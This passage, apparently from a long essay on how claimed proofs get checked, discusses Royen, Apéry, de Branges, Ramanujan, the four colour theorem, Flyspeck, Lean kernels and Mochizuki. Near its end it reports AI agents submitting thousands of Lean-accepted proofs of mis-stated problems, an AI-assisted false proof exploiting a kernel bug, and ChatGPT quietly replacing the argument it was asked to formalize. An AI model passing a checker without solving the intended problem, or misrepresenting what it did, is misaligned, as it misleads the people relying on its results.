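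Two other claimed proofs had appeared online since 2010, and they may well have been the other two in Klartag's batch. Latała and Matlak (2015), in *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality*, describe both as very long and difficult to check, and report that the first version of one contained a fundamental mistake. Royen cited both papers in his introduction and described his own proof as "totally different and comparatively short". If these were the three proofs, starting with Royen's, the shortest, would have saved a good deal of trouble.

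Royen also made his paper easier to ignore. He had no career to advance and did not want the slow refereeing of a leading journal, so he published in the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*. Few experts knew this journal, and its website listed him as an editor. At a leading journal, an editor would probably have asked at least one specialist to look at the proof.

Rafał Latała, a Polish mathematician, and his student Dariusz Matlak rewrote Royen's proof in December 2015. They found the original "not too easy to follow" because Royen proved a more general theorem and expected readers to know the gamma distributions and fill in some calculations. Their version covers only the Gaussian case and supplies the missing details. News of the proof then spread slowly. Tilmann Gneiting, a statistician in Heidelberg, 65 miles from Royen's former university, first heard of it in July 2016.

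The rewritten paper also contains a slip. Its main theorem is stated for "closed symmetric sets", without the word "convex", which makes it false. On a line, for example, the points within distance 1 of zero and the points at distance 1 or more from zero form two closed symmetric sets. These sets meet only at two points, so a random point has zero chance of landing in both. The slip does no harm because the abstract includes the missing word and the proof uses convexity, but in a stranger's manuscript it might have given a reader a reason to stop.

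### Apéry's lecture

Roger Apéry had an audience of experts when he presented a proof in Marseille in June 1978. It concerned the number

ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + … ≈ 1.2020569.

Leonhard Euler had found exact formulas for the corresponding sums with even powers, but for more than two hundred years nobody could even prove that ζ(3) is irrational, that is, not a ratio of two whole numbers. Apéry, a French mathematician in his sixties, said he could. Alfred van der Poorten attended his lecture and recalls in *A Proof that Euler Missed* (1997) that scepticism was widespread beforehand and that the lecture turned it into "rank disbelief". Apéry is said to have replied "They grow in my garden" when someone asked where one of his equations came from.

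His way of calculating did not help. Batut and Mendes France (1980), in *A propos de l'irrationalité de ∑ 1/n³*, show that he began by putting values into an identity that made its terms infinite from some point on. He carried on regardless and arrived at a correct series,

ζ(3) = 5/2 × (1/(1³ · 2) − 1/(2³ · 6) + 1/(3³ · 20) − …),

whose first five terms already give 1.20207. According to Scientific American's *Mysterious Constant That Makes Mathematicians Despair*, someone in the audience checked Apéry's equation on an electronic calculator and found that it held, which won back the room's attention.

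The heart of the proof can be tested in the same way. It is a rule for producing each term of a sequence from the two before it:

n³u(n) = (34n³ − 51n² + 27n − 5)u(n−1) − (n−1)³u(n−2).

For n = 2, the recurrence is 8u(2) = 117u(1) − u(0). The starting values 1 and 5 give a sequence a(n) with a(2) = (585 − 1)/8 = 73. The starting values 0 and 6 give a sequence b(n) with b(2) = 702/8 = 351/4.

| n | a(n) | b(n) | b(n)/a(n) |
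|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 73 | 351/4 | 1.20205479 |
| 3 | 1,445 | 62,531/36 | 1.20205690 |

The ratio at n = 2 agrees with ζ(3) to five decimal places, and the ratio at n = 3 agrees to eight. The a(n) are also whole numbers, although the rule divides by n³ at each step. A faulty rule would be very unlikely to produce either result, so a few minutes of arithmetic gives good evidence that Apéry had found something real.

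But the arithmetic does not prove that ζ(3) is irrational. The ratios might approach a number that differs from ζ(3) in the hundredth decimal place. Even if they approach ζ(3) exactly, that is not enough, because fractions can approach a rational number too. The proof also needs to control the denominators. Beukers (2003), in *Consequences of Apéry's work on ζ(3)*, who had left the lecture in "utter confusion", sets out the argument. Let d(n) be the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n. Apéry needed three facts:

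- a(n) and d(n)³b(n) are always whole numbers.
- b(n) − a(n)ζ(3) is never zero.
- This difference shrinks at least as fast as (√2 − 1)⁴ⁿ, which is about 0.0294ⁿ.

Suppose ζ(3) = p/q. Multiplying the difference by q·d(n)³ gives a nonzero whole number. But the difference shrinks faster than d(n)³ grows, which is roughly like e³ⁿ, or 20.1ⁿ, so the product shrinks roughly like 0.59ⁿ and eventually falls below 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so ζ(3) cannot be a fraction.

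Apéry had explicit formulas for both sequences, using sums of binomial coefficients, and they make the whole-number claims fairly easy to prove. But the speed of convergence comes from the rule, so he also had to show that the formulas obey it, and the lecture offered no proof of this. *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)* (Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote, 2019) calls this step by far the most difficult part of his exposition. Don Zagier proved it by writing the relevant combination of terms as a difference U(n, k) − U(n, k−1), so that almost everything cancels when one adds over k. *Apéry Limits* (2020) credits this argument with starting creative telescoping, a method computers now use to find and prove such rules.

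Henri Cohen and van der Poorten, with Zagier's help, had a complete proof about two months after the lecture. Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote also name Hendrik Lenstra as a collaborator, but Batut and Mendes France, writing much nearer the time, call an earlier report of his involvement an error. A few months after the announcement, Beukers found a much simpler proof using integrals. Proof assistants have since checked both approaches. Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote followed Apéry's in Coq, and *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3) in Lean 4* (Liu, Zhang and Zhi, 2025) followed Beukers's. For years, nobody noticed that the theorem statement in Coq had one equals sign where there should have been two, which made it trivial, although the proof underneath did establish the intended statement.

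Apéry's listeners were right that he had not given them a complete proof, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that he did not have one. Checking with a calculator gave them a reason to keep working on the proof.

### De Branges and his record

Louis de Branges, of Purdue University, had a history of mistaken claims. In 1984 he announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which dates from 1916. Take a function

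f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

on the disc of complex numbers of size less than 1, and suppose it never takes the same value twice there. The conjecture says that the size of aₙ is at most n. Mathematicians had proved it only up to n = 6.

Twenty years earlier de Branges had announced, with James Rovnyak, a solution to another famous question, the invariant subspace problem, and the proof had failed. After this and other wrong announcements, people were wary, and the new proof seemed less likely to be right. It was also harder to check, because it came at the end of a book manuscript several hundred pages long and used a style of operator theory that few specialists in the conjecture knew.

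His proof depended on certain sums of polynomials never being negative, and Walter Gautschi, a colleague at Purdue, tested this by computer. The inequality held in every case Gautschi tried, enough to cover roughly the first thirty coefficients. He then telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on such polynomials, who recognised the inequality as one that he and George Gasper had published in 1976. Gautschi's test was more informative than checking the conjecture itself on examples, because it tested a step the proof relied on.

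De Branges spent part of that spring in Leningrad, where a seminar on geometric function theory went through the argument with him over several long sessions. One member was Isaak Milin. De Branges had actually proved Milin's 1971 conjecture, which implies Bieberbach's. The group confirmed the proof and helped rewrite it in the language of classical function theory. The published version, from 1985, was sixteen pages long. Its strategy resembles Royen's. The proof deforms the function gradually and follows a quantity that never decreases and ends at zero, so the quantity cannot have started above zero.

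The experts who hesitated were reasonable to judge de Branges by his record, which was a fair guide to most of his big claims. He later announced several proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that other mathematicians did not accept. In Leningrad he found people who knew the subject, had weeks to study his proof, and could ask him what he meant.

### Ramanujan's letters

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent G. H. Hardy in Cambridge a letter containing about 120 formulas, with hardly any proofs. There is little evidence for the common story that two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, had already turned him away. The novelist C. P. Snow, a friend of Hardy's, wrote in his 1967 foreword to Hardy's *A Mathematician's Apology* that two eminent English mathematicians had returned Ramanujan's manuscripts without comment, but it was later biographers who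 named them. No correspondence between Ramanujan and either Baker or Hobson seems to have survived, so we do not know what he sent them or whether they read it.

A third case is better documented. In 1912 an engineering professor in Madras sent some of Ramanujan's work to M. J. M. Hill of University College London. Hill replied that Ramanujan had some ability but did not understand divergent series, citing results such as 1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12. This is false for ordinary sums, but Ramanujan had his own way of assigning values to such series, and −1/12 is the zeta function's value at −1. Hill read the work and applied the usual definition correctly, but did not guess that Ramanujan was using another one. Apéry's audience was in a similar position when he presented infinite terms.

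Hardy spent an evening on the letter with his colleague J. E. Littlewood. He recognised some of the formulas and could prove others with effort, but a few continued fractions were unlike anything he had seen. One of them was

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) · e^(2π/5).

Anyone with a table of logarithms can find that both sides of Ramanujan's formula are about 0.998136. Hardy decided that the formulas in the letter had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He also considered fraud, but reasoned that great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill. Some of the letter's claims were wrong, including some about prime numbers.

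The letter gave so few proofs that a reader who ignored it would not have neglected a correct proof. But it was unusually easy to assess, because Hardy could test the formulas one at a time and use those he could settle to judge how far to trust the rest. A reader can't judge a long proof this way, since one bad step can invalidate it.

### The arithmetic of not reading

Suppose 100 people claim to have proved a famous conjecture, two of them are right, and each manuscript takes a day to check. Checking all of them takes 100 days, or 50 days for each correct proof. A mathematician who spends a working week checking five at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a correct one. The reward is also small, since someone else would get the credit for the theorem and the mathematician would presumably hear about the proof anyway, so it is reasonable to leave the manuscripts unread.

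But the news arrives only if somebody reads the right manuscript. When everyone makes the same calculation, both proofs stay unread, and people go on spending years on a solved problem. Mathematicians could avoid this with little effort by having 100 people each read a different manuscript. Without coordination this works less well, because if 100 readers each pick one of 100 manuscripts at random, the chance that nobody picks a given correct one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

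Better sorting also reduces the reading time needed to find each correct proof. In a batch of 100 manuscripts, two of them correct, readers might look for a sign that they can spot at a glance. If it appeared in 80 per cent of correct manuscripts but only 10 per cent of wrong ones, it would pick out, on average, 1.6 correct manuscripts and 9.8 wrong ones. Readers can also save time by stopping at the first fatal mistake, which the table assumes takes two hours of an eight-hour day for a wrong manuscript. The two hours and the percentages are made up for illustration.

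| Strategy | Days spent | Correct proofs found | Days per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything in full | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Read everything, stop at the first fatal mistake | 26.5 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Read in full only those with the sign | 11.4 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Use the sign and stop at the first fatal mistake | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Readers who rely on this sign save a great deal of time but set aside one correct proof in five, and these will mostly be by people who do not look like other mathematicians. The pressure to rely on such signs grows with the number of manuscripts, and AI systems now produce them by the hundred.

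Some signs that a proof is wrong are much more reliable than others. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a half-joking list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. Royen's paper would have done badly on two of them: he had not typed it in TeX, the system on which LaTeX is built, and his techniques looked too weak for the problem. It would have done well on signs that concern the content, because Royen understood the question, cited the earlier partial results, and had a new idea that he could state in a sentence. Typography and the choice of journal are evidence of whether an author belongs to the profession, but only indirect evidence of whether the proof is right.

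A numerical test is useful if a wrong proof would probably fail it. Apéry's ratios and Gautschi's polynomial sums passed tests of this kind. Simulating dart throws would not have helped Klartag. The inequality is true, so the simulation would have been consistent with all three manuscripts, including the one with the mistake. He would have needed to test a step in each proof, such as Royen's claim that the smaller determinants never grow.

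The choice of reader matters at least as much. Richards needed almost no time because he knew the problem and why earlier attempts had failed, whereas someone new to gamma distributions might have needed days. Once one such reader is convinced, others who believe him no longer face a 2 per cent chance of success. Richards told colleagues in 2014, but few of them acted on it. Latała and Matlak wrote out every step, so readers could check the proof without trusting anyone.

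## What happens when a proof is too long for people to check?

Royen's proof was short enough to write out in full, but other proofs have so many cases that even a willing expert cannot check them all. Mathematicians first faced this problem in 1976, with the proof of the four color theorem.

### The four colour theorem

Alfred Kempe's failed proof of 1879 had a sound strategy. If some maps need five colours, at least one of them has the fewest countries, and four colours are enough for every smaller map. Suppose that in every such smallest map one can remove some countries, colour the rest with four colours, and then put the removed countries back without using a fifth. Then four colours are enough for that map too, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five.

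The strategy works for a country with four neighbours. We remove the country and colour the rest of the map. If the neighbours use at most three colours, a fourth is free for the missing country. Otherwise they are, say, red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the gap. We then follow every chain of red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If none reaches the green neighbour, swapping red and green along these chains frees red for the missing country. If one does, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow along the chains from the blue neighbour frees blue. Kempe thought a similar argument worked for five neighbours, but that argument contains the flaw Percy Heawood found.

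Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, used a long list of larger groups of countries, called configurations, in place of the single country with five neighbours. They had to show that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of these configurations, and that it could not contain any of them.

They did the first part by hand. They gave each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner, a formula by Leonhard Euler implies that the charges add up to 12. A smallest counterexample has no country with fewer than five neighbours, so only countries with exactly five have a positive charge. Moving charge between countries does not change the total.

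For example, suppose each country with five neighbours gives 1/5 to every neighbour that has seven or more. Suppose also that no country with five neighbours touches another that has five or six. Each country with five neighbours then gives away its whole charge and ends at 0. A country with n neighbours, where n is at least 7, receives charge from at most half of them, because countries with five neighbours never touch each other. It ends with at most 6 − n + n/10, which is negative. The total would then be 0 or less, but it has to be 12, so some country with five neighbours must touch one with five or six. Appel and Haken used more than 300 such rules to produce a list of nearly two thousand configurations.

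The computer did the second part. It went through the ways of colouring the ring of countries around each configuration and checked, roughly speaking, that each colouring either extends to the configuration or can be made to extend by swaps like Kempe's. A ring of six countries has 31 essentially different colourings, and a ring of fourteen, the largest that Appel and Haken needed, has 199,291. The checks took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

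In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof, so believing it meant trusting something like an experiment. Haken was unmoved by such complaints. He told a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the proof, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?" (quoted in Gamburd, 2026, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*). The critics disputed whether the argument was a proof. They did not claim that the theorem was false or that the program had made a mistake, so this was not a false rejection.

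The part done by hand needed as much scrutiny as the part done by computer. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40 per cent of it for a thesis in 1981 and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. Robin Wilson's history *Four Colours Suffice* describes a lecture Haken's son gave on the proof, where listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer and those under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the original proof, soon gave up, and in 1997 published their own, which had 633 configurations and 32 rules and still needed a computer.

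In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a proof assistant. It covered the bookkeeping as well as the configurations, and Gonthier also proved that the program checking the configurations was correct. This settled that the theorem is true and that the strategy works, but it did not certify what Appel and Haken had written, because Gonthier followed the 1997 version. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that people had been "very upset" about the use of a computer, "but now it's just accepted."

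### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in August 1998. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data, and his student Samuel Ferguson proved one difficult case in his doctoral thesis.

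Hales gave a score to each possible arrangement of balls around a central one, defined so that any packing denser than Kepler's would have to contain an arrangement scoring above a certain limit. He then joined the centres of nearby balls to form a network, and a computer listed about 5,000 networks that an arrangement above the limit could have. To test a network, he replaced the exact geometry with simpler linear inequalities that every arrangement of that shape must satisfy, and had the computer find the highest score they allowed. If that score was not above the limit, he could rule out the network. This required solving about 100,000 optimization problems.

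Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, asked for the paper and assembled twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth. They had some reason to be wary. Wu-Yi Hsiang had announced a proof of the same conjecture in 1990, and when Fejes Tóth reviewed the published version, he found that many of its key statements had no acceptable proof.

The panel ran a seminar on Hales's proof and worked on it for about four years. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. MacPherson wrote to Hales that they would not be able to in future either, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem". He explained that the referees were 99 per cent certain because they had tested many individual claims, some of which took weeks to confirm, and every one had turned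 out to be right.

Checks of this kind are better evidence of how careful an author is than of whether a proof is free of errors. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and referees check 300 of them, chosen at random. If 1 per cent of all the steps were wrong, the chance of finding no mistake would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a clean result makes an error rate that high unlikely. But if only one step is wrong, the referees have a 97 per cent chance of missing it. Hales's referees did better than this because they could choose the steps that looked most doubtful, but checking a sample could not make them certain that the proof was correct.

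The *Annals* adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs, which it would consider only for exceptionally important theorems. The policy set two conditions:

- Referees must check the human part of the proof, which reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, in the traditional way.
- They need not check the computer part line by line, but must examine how the authors have eliminated or minimized possible errors.

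One such precaution is interval arithmetic. A program stores √2 as the range from 1.4142 to 1.4143, instead of rounding it to 1.4142, and carries both bounds through the calculation, so rounding cannot make a false inequality look true. The authors also had to deposit their code and its output with the journal. In 2005 the *Annals* printed 121 pages of Hales's argument, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the full version in 2006.

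### Flyspeck

Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent certainty, so in 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof. He expected it to take twenty years.

Some of the Flyspeck project's early results concerned what the referees had been unable to check. In 2006 Gertrud Bauer, Tobias Nipkow and Paula Schultz used a verified program to confirm that Hales's list of networks was complete. They also removed unnecessary entries, cutting the list from 5,128 networks to 2,771. In 2010 Hales and five colleagues published a list of errata in the original proof, none of them fatal.

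The team finished on 10 August 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the project took about 20 years of human work and produced about 500,000 lines. Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team used two proof assistants, Isabelle for the list of networks and HOL Light for the rest, so they had to copy the statement of one result from Isabelle into HOL Light and trust that it meant the same in both.

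Flyspeck showed that the referees' forecast was right. But Hales's team, like Gonthier, formalized a revised proof, which partly used a different way of dividing up space, so they did not certify the paper the panel had read. The effort such projects take has since fallen sharply. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in eleven days.

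### How a proof assistant works

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Mathematicians adopted this definition but almost never write such proofs, because they would be unbearably long (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Computers can handle proofs of that length. Nicolaas de Bruijn created the first proof assistant, Automath, in 1967 (Hariharan, 2026, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*).

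In Lean, the user first writes the statement in a formal language. A very simple one is that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

`p ∧ q → q ∧ p`

The next thing needed is a proof term, an expression that contains the whole argument. Lean treats a proof of "if A then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof term for the statement above is

`fun h => And.intro h.right h.left`

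The kernel, a small program that decides whether to accept the proof, then works out what each part of this term proves, starting with the innermost parts.

| Part of the term | What it proves |
|---|---|
| `h` | p and q (assumed) |
| `h.right` | q |
| `h.left` | p |
| `And.intro h.right h.left` | q and p |
| The whole function | If p and q, then q and p |

The kernel compares the last line with the statement and accepts the proof because they agree. If the user had swapped `h.left` and `h.right`, the term would have proved "if p and q, then p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it. The kernel checks a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the same way, but the term is far larger.

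People rarely write these terms themselves. They give short commands, such as "use induction" or "simplify", and other parts of Lean build the term. An AI system can supply the commands or write the term directly. A sound kernel will reject a faulty term however unreliable its author is. Users must still check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean accept a missing step with a warning.

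HOL Light does not keep proof terms. Only its kernel can create a theorem, and only by applying the rules of logic. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, prefers this design and considers stored proof terms dead weight. However, storing a proof term lets anyone check it with a second kernel written by somebody else.

Kernels can have bugs too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive integer and repeatedly halve even numbers and replace odd numbers n by 3n + 1, you always reach 1. The proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel accepted the proof because it failed to check certain arguments in one kind of definition, and one of these contained a malformed expression.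 An independent kernel called nanoda did check those arguments, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that the proof also exploited.

The Lean developers fixed the fault within an hour of receiving a minimal example. Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, by October, users could run four additional kernels with one command, including one with a mathematical proof that it is consistent. A false theorem would now have to get past several different programs.

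### Does the statement say what people meant?

No number of kernels can tell whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. This usually leaves much less to read than the proof. Flyspeck has half a million lines, but its main theorem is short. Take any set of points that are at least 2 apart, which are the centres of balls of radius 1, and let N(r) be the number of them within distance r of a fixed point. The theorem states that for some constant c and every r ≥ 1,

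N(r) ≤ (π/√18) · r³ + c · r².

The balls counted by N(r) fill about N(r)/r³ of the large ball of radius r, and the term with c becomes negligible as r grows, so the statement implies that no packing is denser than Kepler's. A reader who understands these few lines and the definitions behind them can ignore the rest.

Small slips in a formal statement can still change its meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

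That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would attract attention. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is worse. An old problem is to find a box whose edges, face diagonals and long diagonal all have whole-number lengths. If the formal version did not exclude zero, edges of 3, 4 and 0 would solve it, since the face diagonals would be 5, 4 and 3 and the long diagonal would be 5. The kernel would correctly accept this as a solution to the formal version, but it would not solve the original problem.

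Something like this happened on a large scale in late 2026. The website Left to Solve invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems stated in Lean and promises that "A proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts." At one point in November it listed 368 accepted proofs, mostly of known results, and no solved open problem. Days later, however, Tom's Guide published *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. On 2 December the computer scientist Richard DeMillo pointed out, in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), that people still needed to judge thousands of the accepted proofs, and that many had already been judged to address the wrong mathematical question. DeMillo has criticised formal verification since the 1970s and gives no count of the misdirected proofs. But one would expect this failure when thousands of people and agents compete to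 get past a checker that tests proofs only against the formal statement.

Experts can usually spot a bad statement quickly if its definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which people have vetted. Bad statements are harder to spot in newer subjects. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The statement of an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

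According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right is that the AI proved it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out any of the groups, because if they did, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. It is weaker evidence that the definitions don't let in too many groups, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

### A correct formal proof beside a doubtful written one

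Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof that comes with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT an argument based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone told only that the proof had been checked in Lean would wrongly trust the written argument.

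They found milder mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest results in the Lean code use m + 5. The two versions rely on different infinite sums, one with terms shrinking like 1/k³ and the other like 1/k⁴. Both sums converge, so the Lean version just uses one more derivative than it needs to. In another place, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments.

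Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. They argue that someone who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives cannot cite the Lean proof as support and has to check the paper in the usual way. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result applies to a method that must work for every possible text, so people can still compare one paper with its code.

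Some mismatches are much more obvious. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of the theorems it posted in October 2026, and Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers can easily assume that if a paper comes with Lean code, its main theorem has been checked in Lean.

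### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Heegner's and Hales's proofs were eventually accepted, but a long, difficult proof that experts doubt may also be wrong. Experts have disputed Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture since 2012 and still have not accepted it.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. R is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, each used once. It is usually larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, for example, R is 2 · 11 · 3 · 5 = 330. But sometimes c is larger, as in 5 + 27 = 32, where R is only 30. If the conjecture is true, c can never exceed R by much. More precisely, for every exponent s greater than 1 there is a constant K such that c is always less than K · Rˢ.

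Mochizuki, a respected number theorist in Kyoto, posted four papers totalling about 500 pages, written in mathematical language he had invented. Readers could follow the definitions but had trouble seeing which steps proved the result. By the end of 2017, several had independently got stuck on the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent about a week in Kyoto discussing it with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi.

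A heavily simplified version shows what they disagreed about. Let h measure the size of a, b and c, and let E be a quantity that depends mainly on the primes dividing them. Mochizuki's theory compares h with multiples of itself by the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on. With three squares, the average multiple is 14/3, and the corollary would give

(14/3) · h ≤ h + E.

It follows that h is at most 3E/11. A bound of this kind on h is what the abc conjecture needs.

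The two sides of the inequality come from separate copies of the same mathematical structures, each with its own copy of the real numbers for measuring size. To compare them, one has to specify how the copies correspond. Scholze and Stix argued that doing this consistently makes the squares disappear and reduces the inequality to h ≤ h + E, which is true for every h and so puts no limit on h. By their account, Mochizuki answered on the last day that the comparison holds up to a certain blurring. They replied that the blurring would have to be at least as large as the squares, which would make E too big to be useful.

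Mochizuki replied in writing that Scholze and Stix had discussed a different theory. He said they had treated as identical some copies that the argument must keep apart, and he agreed that the simplified version was meaningless. Scholze and Stix had acknowledged that their simplifications were radical and that someone might object on these grounds. But they did not see how keeping the copies apart would rescue the inequality, and Mochizuki's explanations did not persuade them.

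The journal that published the papers in 2021 belongs to Mochizuki's institute, and he was its chief editor, although he took no part in handling them. This should not count for much on its own, since the journal that published Royen's proof also listed him as an editor on its website. Kirti Joshi, of the University of Arizona, later announced his own proof of the disputed corollary and of abc, but Scholze and Mochizuki both rejected it.

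Heegner's proof also used unfamiliar theory and found few willing readers, so Mochizuki's supporters could cite it as a precedent. But Heegner's critics repeated an objection that none of them had traced through the paper. Scholze and Stix identified the step they disputed, explained their reasons in writing and discussed them with Mochizuki in person. He did not convince them, though Louis de Branges had convinced the experts in Leningrad in similar circumstances. A correct proof also tends to become easier with time, as other people find shorter versions or use its methods elsewhere. Nobody has done this for Corollary 3.12 in a way that convinces the sceptics. None of this proves Mochizuki wrong, but an error would explain fourteen years of argument at least as well as a correct proof would.

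Number theorists continued to treat abc as unproved. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026), from March, assumes it, even in its Lean code. On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved abc and several other famous conjectures with Claude. The next day, Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported that he had so far released only the formal statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and that the dispute over Mochizuki's work remained unresolved.

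When Alpöge's proofs appear, a proof assistant can settle whether the abc conjecture is true. This will not settle who was right in the Kyoto dispute, because Scholze and Stix never said the conjecture was false, only that Mochizuki had not proved it.

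## Why did scientists reject claims that later proved right?

When a measurement contradicts a theory, either may be wrong. Astronomers in 1925 and many crystallographers in the 1980s trusted the theory and rejected the measurement. Obstetricians in the 1840s and geologists in the 1920s asked how the claimed effects could work and got poor answers.

### What stars consist of

In 1925 Cecilia Payne, a doctoral student at the Harvard College Observatory, calculated that stars consist mostly of hydrogen, followed by helium. Most astronomers thought that stars had much the same composition as the Earth. Henry Norris Russell of Princeton, the leading American authority on the subject, had published this view in 1914, as *The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (2025) recounts.

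Each element in a star's atmosphere absorbs light at its own wavelengths, leaving dark lines in the spectrum. The Sun's spectrum has strong lines of iron, calcium and other elements common in rocks, so the Sun seemed to contain a lot of them. According to *First Light* (2022), Payne was the first to work through the mathematics of ionization theory for stars, and she found that the strength of a line does not directly show how much of the element is present.

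An atom produces a given line only when it is in the right energy state, and the temperature decides how many atoms are. Hydrogen's visible lines come from atoms in the second energy level. For each atom in the lowest level, the number in the second is

4 · e^(−118,400/T),

where T is the temperature in kelvins. At the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 K, this works out at one atom in 180 million. Nearly all the Sun's calcium atoms, by contrast, are in the state that produces calcium's two strongest lines. Calcium therefore leaves stronger lines than hydrogen does, although the Sun has roughly half a million hydrogen atoms for every calcium atom. At 10,000 K the formula gives one atom in 35,000, and hydrogen's lines are far stronger. Two stars with the same composition can therefore have very different spectra. *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (2024) attributes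 the whole sequence of stellar spectra almost entirely to temperature.

When Payne corrected for temperature, her proportions for most of the heavier elements were close to those in the Earth's crust, but hydrogen came out about a million times as abundant as the metals. Her supervisor, Harlow Shapley, sent a draft to Russell, his own former supervisor. Russell replied that the hydrogen result was "clearly impossible". Payne kept the figures in her thesis but wrote that the enormous abundance of hydrogen and helium was "almost certainly not real".

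Russell had some grounds for doubt. Ionization theory was only a few years old, and it assumes that the gas is in equilibrium, which nobody had shown for the outer layers of a star. But the method had just given sensible answers for most other elements, and no ordinary error could account for the hydrogen figure. Taking the Sun's temperature to be 5,500 K instead of 5,800 K changes the formula's result by a factor of three, but the hydrogen figure differed from Russell's expectation by a factor of many thousands. He based that expectation on rocks, which are poor evidence about hydrogen because a planet as small as the Earth cannot hold on to so light a gas.

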